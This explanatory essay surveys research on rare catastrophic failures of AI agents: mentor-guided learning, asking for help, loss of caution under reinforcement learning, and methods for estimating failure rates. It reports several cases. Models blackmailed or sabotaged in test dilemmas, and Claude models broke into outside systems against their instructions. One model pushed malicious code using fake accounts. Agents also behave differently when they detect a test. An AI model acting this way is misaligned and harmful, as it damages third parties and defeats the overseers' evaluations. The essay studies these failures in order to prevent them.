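The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the rest. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. A wrong action carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is one in 77,000.

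Real environments usually have more pattern than that, and the second theorem covers those that do. It assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of choices a class can reproduce. Under either condition, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both fall to zero as the number of steps grows.

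The algorithm occasionally makes a query at random and gives more weight to candidate policies that match the answers, which limits the number of mistakes. It also makes a query whenever an input is unlike those it has already queried, which limits the harm from each mistake.

The guarantee depends on what the mentor knows. If the engineer who advises the agent doesn't know that the bridge is weak, the agent can have zero regret and still drive onto it.

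### The "familiar or ask" rule

The 2024 agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds ordinary reward and an environment in which some actions can't be undone and nobody resets the agent. It measures regret by comparing the total reward the agent and the mentor each collect from the same starting point. Under some earlier definitions, regret was measured only from the states the agent had reached, so an agent could get a perfect score after causing a catastrophe because no later action made any difference.

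They proved that an algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Under conditions like those of the second theorem, the average shortfall per step and the rate of asking both fall to zero. The agent follows this rule at each step:

1. A default algorithm, which would learn well if no mistake were catastrophic, proposes an action.
2. Among the stored answers in which the mentor took that action, the agent finds the one from the most similar state.
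3. If the distance to that state is at most ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks, copies the mentor and stores the answer.

Suppose a lorry carries different loads over the bridge, an engineer is the mentor, and ε is 0.5 tonnes.

| Load | Proposed action | Nearest stored answer with that action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 t | Cross | None | Asks; the engineer crosses |
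| 10.3 t | Cross | 10 t | Crosses |
| 14 t | Cross | 10 t | Asks; the engineer takes the slow route |
| 13.8 t | Cross | 10 t | Asks; the engineer takes the slow route |
| 13.7 t | Slow route | 13.8 t | Takes the slow route |

After three questions the agent has started to keep heavy loads off the bridge, and no bridge has had to collapse.

Suppose the bridge fails at any load above 10.2 tonnes. The second journey then ends in a collapse, and the rule gave the agent no reason to ask. Local generalisation does not hold here because the danger rises sharply between two similar loads.

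A danger that grows gradually can also grow too fast for copying to be safe. If the risk of crossing rises by one percentage point per tonne, copying an answer from 0.5 tonnes away can add 0.5 percentage points of risk. That is about 25 times the shortcut's break-even rate of one in 5,001. To keep the added risk below that rate, ε would have to be less than about 20 kilograms.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues discuss a similar case. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a better description of the state would place the two spots far apart. This preserves the assumption that nearby states carry similar risks, but whoever builds the description has to know where the jump is, and it may be that nobody does. The agent itself only needs to measure distances. The researchers acknowledge that this amounts to a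 perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains an open problem.

The description can also leave out relevant details. If it records only the load, a 10-tonne crossing on an icy morning looks identical to the first one. A developer can look for such gaps by collecting pairs of situations that call for different actions and checking that the two descriptions in each pair are more than ε apart.

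*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tried a simpler trigger for asking for help in the video game CoinRun. The agent asked a mentor when it was less sure of its next action than it had usually been in training. This improved its performance in a changed version of the game, even when it asked very rarely. But the agent could make a mistake first and only then ask repeatedly, which would be too late on a bridge, where a single mistake can be a disaster.

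Asking also takes more of the mentor's time as descriptions get richer. With n numbers describing each state, the 2025 bound on questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. The table applies this formula to a million steps, assuming each question takes the mentor one minute. The formula ignores constants, so only the trend is meaningful.

| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a question | Mentor's time |
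|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 530 hours |
| 2 | 10% | 1,700 hours |
| 10 | 53% | 8,900 hours |
| 100 | 93% | 15,600 hours |

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent a dataset at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

### What a language model has read

A language model starts out having read a great deal about disasters it has never encountered, such as collapsed bridges and deleted databases. People tend to take rare losses more seriously when they read the odds than when they learn them from experience. This description-experience gap gives some reason for hope, but the model also has to use what it has read when it acts.

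Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, using 328 scenarios in which earlier agents had acted dangerously, for example by deleting files from a full disk without checking whether the files were needed. Models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when given a general description of the action, and 60% to 88% of the time when shown the record of commands and results. When placed in the same situations, they acted safely at most 26% of the time.

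The 98% is less impressive than it looks because every scenario was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The low score for acting is still informative. It improved when a second copy of the model reviewed a general description of each proposed action, with GPT-4o's share of safe actions rising from 9% to 72%.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Plaut used the same family of simulated tasks and found that GPT-5 scored 2.62 out of 3 for safety, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4.1, with similar helpfulness. So newer models can be much more cautious without becoming much less useful.

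Knowing when to ask seems harder. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave models a tool for asking a simulated person questions. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 91% of the time with all the facts and 39% when it had to ask for the missing ones. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%, and its questions covered only 14% of the missing facts.

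Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward a smaller model for asking about missing facts and penalise it for irrelevant questions. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. But the reward counted every missing fact equally. An agent that might give a patient the wrong dose needs a reward that penalises some omissions much more than others.

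### Whether reinforcement learning keeps that caution

Ordinary reinforcement learning can remove caution quickly. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) trained four models on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem had an answer, so "I don't know" never earned a reward and a guess sometimes did. Training could cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions by more than 80%. The shortcut creates the same incentive when its record contains no disaster, because caution never increases the reward in that record.

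Replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those largely solved this. The three larger models then declined 73% to 90% of new unanswerable maths problems. They also declined at least 70% of unanswerable factual questions, which they hadn't trained on. Accuracy fell by at most five percentage points on four of the five ordinary maths tests and by up to ten on the fifth. The smallest model hardly learned to decline.

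*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect across 20 datasets. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining questions they couldn't answer. By contrast, Plaut found that most safety training survived later training for helpfulness, but that experiment used a fixed set of transcripts instead of reinforcement learning. Caution probably survives if later training still rewards it in some cases, or at least doesn't reward its absence.

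### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares ways of training Claude, Anthropic's language model, to behave well in situations its training didn't cover. The main test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the assistant's values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

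The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. These looked very different from the test because the assistant had no decision of its own to make. Training on them matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model also did better on a separate, broader audit, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test had not improved results on such audits. A developer who trains on cases like those in the test can therefore get a good score while leaving most of the original problem unfixed.

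Explanations mattered here too. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

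The improvement from the documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues tested this only with environments that target harmlessness. They don't claim that their methods would protect a model trained in environments that reward cheating. In separate work on automating this kind of training, Anthropic did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

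Some evidence from ordinary training is encouraging. In September 2026, Anthropic examined a tendency to explain away signs that an action could do real harm. The tendency did not grow during reinforcement learning, and adding more alignment environments reduced it. But Anthropic had also found that Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

Kutasov and colleagues' results are good evidence that explanations carry over to new situations. But blackmail is wrong whatever the odds, while the shortcut is wrong only because of a one-in-1,000 risk, so the results don't show that a model taught this way would give a small probability of disaster the right weight.

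### Forbid, ask or act

If a developer knows that the bridge might collapse but has no episodes in which it does, they can forbid the shortcut, let the agent take it, or have the agent ask an engineer each time. Suppose the engineer can always tell whether the bridge will hold, and each question reduces the reward by 0.1.

| Chance of collapse | Forbid | Act without asking | Ask every time |
|---|---|---|---|
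| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | −4.0 | +0.90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.90 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | +0.995 | +0.90 |

Asking is better than acting whenever the penalty for a question is less than 5,000 × p, which here means p is above one in 50,000. The developer therefore only needs to judge whether p is above or below that figure. The engineer's accuracy matters more than the penalty for asking. If the engineer misses one collapse in ten, the value of asking in the first row drops from 0.90 to 0.40.

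A ban is better when a mistake would be irreversible, the forbidden action is easy to name, and the agent loses little by avoiding it. It also works when nobody is available to answer. An explicit ban can also stop behaviour that hints do not. Anthropic replayed a security test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, but a clear statement that access was prohibited stopped the attack.

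Bans cover only the dangers someone has named, and a broad ban can itself cause harm. In one of the tasks Plaut used, the user asks an agent to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing could be among the least safe responses. On most of the tasks, a total refusal typically scores 3 out of 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. Offering the user clear options before acting scores 3 and 2, and using tools to find a safe approach before acting scores 3 and 3. An agent that can check the bridge's load limit itself should do that before it asks anyone.

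## Estimating how often a trained agent still fails

No remedy described so far guarantees that a trained agent has stopped causing disasters, so the developer has to estimate how often it still fails before deploying it. The obvious method is to run the agent many times and count the failures. But by the rule of three, n episodes without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

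### What a clean driving record proves

Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would need

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion.

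*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.11 per 100 million miles, so the record is still slightly too short to show that the cars match the human rate. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are far more common. The analysis found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

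The rule of three also assumes that every mile tests the same car on the same mix of roads. Waymo kept changing its software while it collected these miles, so the older miles are weaker evidence about the current version.

Driverless cars can also have a low injury rate and still handle an unusual situation badly. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so an injury count would not include these events. A developer who wants to know how often a car ignores a road closure has to define that as a failure and count it separately.

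### Finding failures with the help of weaker agents

Random testing wastes most episodes on situations the agent handles easily. Uesato and colleagues reduced this waste with a failure predictor, a model that estimates the probability f that the agent will fail from a given starting condition, such as a robot's pose or the shape of a race track. Running the predictor takes almost no compute compared with running the agent.

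A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough training data for the predictor. At its final rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes, their humanoid would fall only two or three times in a run as long as its whole training. So they trained the predictor on episodes from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. Each example recorded the starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random exploration the agent was using, and whether it failed. The developer already has these episodes and doesn't need extra runs to collect them.

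To find a failure, the algorithm draws 10,000 starting poses at random, runs the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent falls. For the driving task, it draws 1,000 tracks each time.

| Median over five agents | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, episodes to find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid, time to find one failure | 77 hours | 6 minutes |
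| Driving, episodes to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving, time to find one failure | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 70 minutes for the humanoid and 5 minutes for driving. Including that time, the search was still 61 times faster for the humanoid and 27 times faster for driving.

They also tried a simpler method, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. For one of the five agents it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those poses without becoming safe in general. A developer who tests only on past failures could therefore wrongly conclude that an agent is safe.

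### From finding failures to measuring their rate

Finding a failure in 33 episodes doesn't tell the developer how often the agent fails in ordinary use. For that, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor as the basis of a proposal distribution:

1. Draw a starting condition at its natural rate.
2. Keep it with probability √f, and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent. Record 1/√f if it fails and 0 if it doesn't.
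4. Average these numbers, then multiply by the average of √f over many natural starting conditions.

The square root accounts for the effect of chance after the start. A pose with 100 times the failure probability of another gets only ten times as many tests. This allocation provably gives the least noisy estimate when the predictor is accurate. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as f is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

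The savings were smaller than for search, because a search can stop at the first failure, while estimating the rate requires accounting for every kind of failure. To estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, random testing needed 510,000 episodes and the new method needed 15,000. For driving, the figures were 11,000 and 750.

Better estimates also help a developer choose which version of an agent to deploy. Uesato and colleagues tested this with the 50 saved versions of their humanoid. Random testing used 500,000 episodes, more than were used in training, but 36 of the 50 versions never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The predictor-based method quickly found failures in the weak versions, and the version selected with it was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

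### When old and new agents fail differently

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its weaker predecessors. The failure rates don't have to match. If every pose has become 1,000 times safer, the predictor will overestimate every risk but still rank the poses correctly. The overestimate doesn't affect the search or the rate estimate, because both depend only on relative risk.

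The assumption fails if training removes the old weaknesses and leaves or creates a different one. Suppose early versions of a delivery robot fell on stairs, and the final version falls only on wet floors. The predictor would direct most tests to stairs. Most evaluations would then include no wet floors, just as they missed the landslides in the section on importance sampling, and their estimated failure rate would be near zero.

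Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel with those guided by the predictor. If the random tests find several failures, the developer uses their estimate, and otherwise uses the predictor's. This requires at most twice as much testing as random tests alone. It limits wasted effort but protects less against missing a weakness, because random tests will probably miss a very rare weakness too. For the humanoid, they also designed the predictor to assign higher risks to poses unlike any in its training data, which directs some tests to unfamiliar situations.

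The predictor can't help with the shortcut from earlier sections. Every journey starts the same way and has the same chance of a bridge collapse, so there are no riskier starting conditions for it to find.

### Changing the environment at every step

Many failures depend on what happens during an episode, such as another driver braking suddenly. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) treat the environment as an adversary that acts at every step. Their algorithm learns the probability of failure from each state and uses it to change the environment's behaviour:

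new probability of an event = true probability × (failure probability after the event / failure probability before it)

Suppose another car brakes suddenly with probability 1%. The chance of a crash is 20% if it does and 0.1% if it doesn't, so the overall chance is about 0.3%. The algorithm simulates sudden braking with probability 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.003, or about 67%. It then corrects for the change with importance weights.

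In one test, a car turned left across the path of another car, with a true crash probability of 1.7 in a million. The algorithm's estimate stabilized after about 1,000 episodes, whereas random testing would need 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of even one crash. However, the estimates from five runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, larger than the probability itself. The method therefore gives a rough order of magnitude, and a single run could be badly wrong.

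The comparison methods did worse. One produced crashes even more often but estimated their probability at almost zero in every run. Xu and colleagues suspect it had concentrated on a few kinds of crash and left out the rest. Another divided the continuous positions and speeds into coarse cells, and its estimate was about 1,400 times too high.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses two further problems. At the start there may be no failures to learn from, so the algorithm first treats the most dangerous few per cent of episodes as failures, learns to produce those, and then raises the threshold until only real failures count. A single proposal may also produce only one kind of failure, so the algorithm trains several and combines them. In a pendulum-balancing task, this method was more accurate than random testing and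 used fewer samples.

Raising the threshold gradually requires a score that measures how close an episode came to failing. Uesato and colleagues rejected this type of method for their tasks because they recorded only whether the agent failed. It also wouldn't work on the shortcut, because the shortcut has no near misses.

### Measuring the worst episodes

A developer who trained an agent on CVaR may want to measure CVaR as well. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, a paper from September 2026, assume that the developer can start the environment in any chosen state and observe a single step. This is often possible in a simulator, and sometimes with a language model, whose prompt the developer can reconstruct. The question is which states to test most:

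1. Test every combination of state and action a few times in a pilot run.
2. Use the results to build a rough model of the environment.
3. Calculate how much the outcomes of each combination change the CVaR estimate. The standard deviation of this effect is the combination's influence.
4. Divide most of the remaining tests in proportion to influence, and spread the rest evenly.

A combination with three times the influence of another gets about three times as many tests. In the paper's theoretical example, ten situations are equally common and have the same average and variance of reward, but only one can produce returns low enough to make the CVaR estimate uncertain. With a large testing budget, concentrating tests on that situation reduces the mean squared error to a tenth of what equal testing gives.

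In a grid world with a cliff, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete episodes with the same number of steps. But the pilot can miss a rare outcome, and the method then runs too few tests on the combination that matters. In experiments where language models repeatedly reviewed their own answers, the method's error was 38% higher than with equal testing for one model and 77% higher for another. Averaging the allocation with one based on how often the agent visits each state cut the error to less than a tenth of that from equal testing for all six models. These experiments drew from recorded response probabilities, so they don't measure the cost of live testing.

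Bourigault and colleagues also proved a result that matters for very rare disasters. If the chance of anything less than the best possible return is below the risk level α, then

CVaR = (expected return − (1 − α) × best return) / α

For the shortcut at α = 5%, this is (−4.001 − 0.95) / 0.05 ≈ −99, the value calculated earlier. CVaR then adds no information to the average, and the best way to divide the tests is the same for both. When the researchers had models check financial calculations, errors were often this rare, and an allocation designed for the average did at least as well as the tail-based one. The tail-based method is more useful when bad outcomes are common enough that their severity varies within the worst α of episodes.

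### Rare outputs over many prompts

A language model can fail because it gets an unusual prompt or because it happens to sample a bad response. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the first cause. They always took the model's top-scoring next token, so that the output depended only on the prompt, and estimated how often random prompts would produce a particular token.

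They used three small models and eight types of random prompt, such as strings of Python code. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which the researchers measured with 4.3 billion prompts per case. Each estimator could run the model only about 65,000 times. They compared four:

- The first estimator scores each possible prompt token by how much it raises the target's score, then samples high-scoring tokens more often and weights the results.
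- The second changes one token at a time in a random walk towards prompts that favour the target. It can find combinations of tokens that work only together.
- The third, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the model's internal activations on each prompt into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.
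- The fourth fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score, and extrapolates.

The two importance-sampling methods did best, followed by QLD. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The first importance-sampling method worked better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

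Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because these methods don't require finding a prompt that triggers the failure. For some models, finding one may be practically impossible even though the probability of failure is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

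Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that Wu and Hilton's original comparison relied on true probabilities that a developer testing a real model doesn't know. The importance-sampling methods often found no triggering prompt for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero, where Wu and Hilton's accuracy score is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

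Parulekar and Liu's own estimator also works on activations, but in stages. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target, generates variations of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each stage. If half pass each time, 30 stages can estimate a probability of about one in a billion.

The best estimator depended on how overestimates and underestimates were weighted. When they counted about equally, the new estimator had the lowest error on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, QLD was better because it tends to overestimate. A developer might therefore prefer QLD when deciding whether to release a dangerous system, but might not when deciding which of many alarms to investigate.

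These results all concern single output tokens and prompts made of independent random tokens. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could filter out a forbidden token, and that the failures people worry about involve long responses or actions.

### Rare responses to the same prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied complete responses to a fixed prompt, testing five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most predictable response to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

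To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a refusal-weakening vector to its internal activations. They kept the copy close to the original by mixing the two models' predictions or by letting the original finish a response the copy had started. They then corrected for the alteration with importance weights. The estimates matched those from random sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

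Small changes in a request's wording can matter more than any error in the estimate. For one request, the Phi-4 model's estimated chance of a harmful response was five in a trillion, but a paraphrase raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 random samples, which is too few to confirm the first figure but enough to check the second. The general finding also held up when they sampled directly from the riskiest paraphrases.

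The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. It also can't detect harm that the judge misses. The experiments covered single responses from models that don't reason before answering, so they don't show how well the method works for agents that take many actions.

### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

A model in use receives far more prompts than any test includes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous the worst of those prompts will be. They estimate each test prompt's probability of producing the bad behaviour, take the ten highest, and fit a straight line:

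log(1/n) = a × [−log(−log p)] + b

Only one prompt in n has a probability above p, and a and b are the fitted constants. Extending the line gives p for a larger n.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts each have a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is about 10⁻² for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably have found no failures.

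Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test prompts instead of only the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time.

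On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these errors were on tiny probabilities, because the main experiments measured the chance of one exact sentence. A smaller experiment counted any response that contained the key information. Its forecasts of whether the worst prompt would have more than a 50% chance of producing such a response were right 75% of the time.

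The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users change their behaviour, as people trying to misuse a model usually do. They also needed many samples to measure how likely each prompt was to produce a general behaviour. Angell and colleagues' estimator needs fewer samples, and they used its results to forecast the risk from unseen paraphrases.

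### A procedure

The first step is to set a tolerable failure rate based on expected use. If an agent will run a million tasks a year and the developer accepts one destructive failure in ten years, the tolerable rate is one failure in 10 million tasks. Choosing this number before testing is safer because the results can't influence it.

The second step is to calculate how many random tests are enough. The middle column below gives the number of tests expected to produce about five failures, in line with Uesato and colleagues' humanoid results. The last column gives the number needed for a chosen sampling error, 1 / (rate × error²), which comes from rearranging the earlier formula.

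| Failure rate | Clean tests needed to rule out a higher rate | Tests to estimate the rate within a factor of 3 | Tests for a typical error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5 billion | 100 billion |

To have a good chance of passing a test that allows no failures, the agent needs a true failure rate well below the tolerable rate. It will pass only 22% of the time if its true rate is half the tolerable rate, and 74% of the time if its true rate is a tenth of it.

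If the developer can run enough random tests, they have no reason to use anything more complicated. Otherwise, the choice of estimator depends on what they can control.

| What the developer has | Estimator | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Records of weaker versions and a choice of starting conditions | Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor | The final agent fails in new ways |
| A simulator with adjustable events at each step | Xu and colleagues' or Corso and colleagues' adaptive sampling | The proposal leaves out a kind of failure |
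| The ability to restart from any state | Tail-Influence Sampling | The pilot misses a rare outcome |
| A language model's weights and a judge of harm | Angell and colleagues' unsafe copy | The judge misses some harm |
| Risk estimates for a sample of typical prompts | Jones and colleagues' forecast | Future prompts differ from the sample |

The last step is to compare the estimate with the results of random tests. Suppose the estimator gives a failure rate of one in 100,000, and the developer runs 500,000 random tests. If the estimate is right, they should expect about five failures, and the chances of seeing none or of seeing 12 or more are each below 1%. Either result would be a reason to distrust the estimator, and 12 or more would also be a reason to delay deployment.

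If the estimated failure rate is one in 100 million episodes, 500,000 random tests will probably produce no failures, whether the estimate is right or 50 times too low. The developer can instead test the estimator on an earlier version of the agent that fails once in 10,000 episodes, where random tests can measure the true rate. They can also add a known fault to the simulator and check that the estimator finds it. These checks can expose a faulty estimator, but they can't rule out a new kind of failure in the final agent, or one that appears only when the agent detects that it isn't being tested.

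## Which remedies hold up as agents grow more capable

An estimated failure rate applies to one version of an agent doing one mix of tasks. Developers keep replacing agents with more capable ones, which people use more often, trust with longer tasks and give more tools. More capable agents may also be better at recognising when a setting is artificial. Any of these changes can undermine a remedy that worked on an earlier agent.

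### More episodes, and longer ones

Suppose a disaster has a probability of one in ten million per episode, and training runs for a million episodes. The chance that training contains no such disaster is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. If people then run the agent a billion times, they should expect about 100 disasters. The developer would need about 30 million training episodes for a 95% chance of including at least one disaster.

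A more capable agent may have a lower p, the chance of disaster per episode. But if people use it ten times as much, p has to fall by a factor of ten to keep the expected number of disasters the same, and a lower p makes disasters harder to find in training. If p is one in 100 million, there is a 99% chance that a million training episodes will include no disasters.

Tasks are getting longer too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of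 tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons don't measure the risk of rare disasters, because a model that completes half of its 27-hour tasks could do serious damage in one of every thousand, or in none.

If each hour of work carries a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster, a 27-hour task carries a chance of about one in 370,000. Longer tasks alone don't make the disaster less likely to appear in training, because one 27-hour episode contains as many risky hours as 27 one-hour episodes. Disasters that require a particular sequence of actions are harder to catch. An agent with 50 kinds of action can combine them in 2,500 ordered pairs and 6.25 million sequences of four, so as tasks get longer, the number of possible sequences quickly exceeds what any training run can sample.

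OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access, and before restoring limited access it built new evaluations from those failures and began monitoring whole runs.

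### Rare overall, common in certain conditions

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, comprising seven runs, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A search of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many unrelated evaluations, found no other case as severe, which makes the rate about one in 70 million.

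When Anthropic recreated similar conditions in a simulation, with a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. That figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The one-in-70-million figure includes a great many transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to do such harm. But the difference is large enough to suggest splitting p in two:

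p = chance that the dangerous conditions arise × chance of failure when they do

The same pattern appeared in a cybersecurity test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, although no real-world harm resulted.

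A failure that occurs in a fifth of runs is easy to find once somebody creates the right conditions. Anthropic had never tested those conditions, which were a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. For disasters of this kind, a developer gains more from varying the conditions than from running more episodes in familiar ones. But in the shortcut example, every journey crosses the bridge and the bridge rarely collapses, so only more journeys or a higher simulated rate of collapse will help.

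### When staged disasters look staged

Oversampling and adversarial training both rely on staged disasters. If some feature distinguishes staged episodes from real ones, an agent can learn to avoid disasters only when that feature is present. The agent can learn this without intending to deceive, because the feature helps predict the return.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 500 simulated journeys on the shortcut end in a collapse. Suppose the simulator draws the wrong shadows on every bridge that collapses and on 100 of the 400 that hold. With importance weights, each collapse contributes −25 and each journey without a collapse about +1.25.

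| Bridges | Collapses | Clean journeys | Estimated return of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shadows | 100 | 100 | −19 |
| Normal shadows | 0 | 300 | +1 |
| All | 100 | 400 | −4 |

The overall estimate is correct, so a developer who checks only that number will see no problem. But the agent learns to avoid only the bridges with wrong shadows, so it will cross every real bridge, because real bridges have normal shadows.

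The sign does this much damage only if it is fairly reliable. If more than about 15 of the 100 collapses had normal shadows, the agent would learn to avoid bridges with normal shadows too. A developer can check for such a sign by training a separate classifier to distinguish staged episodes from real ones. If the classifier identifies nearly all the staged disasters, the agent could probably learn to do so too.

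Evidence is growing that language models react to signs of a test. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. The improvement could come from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

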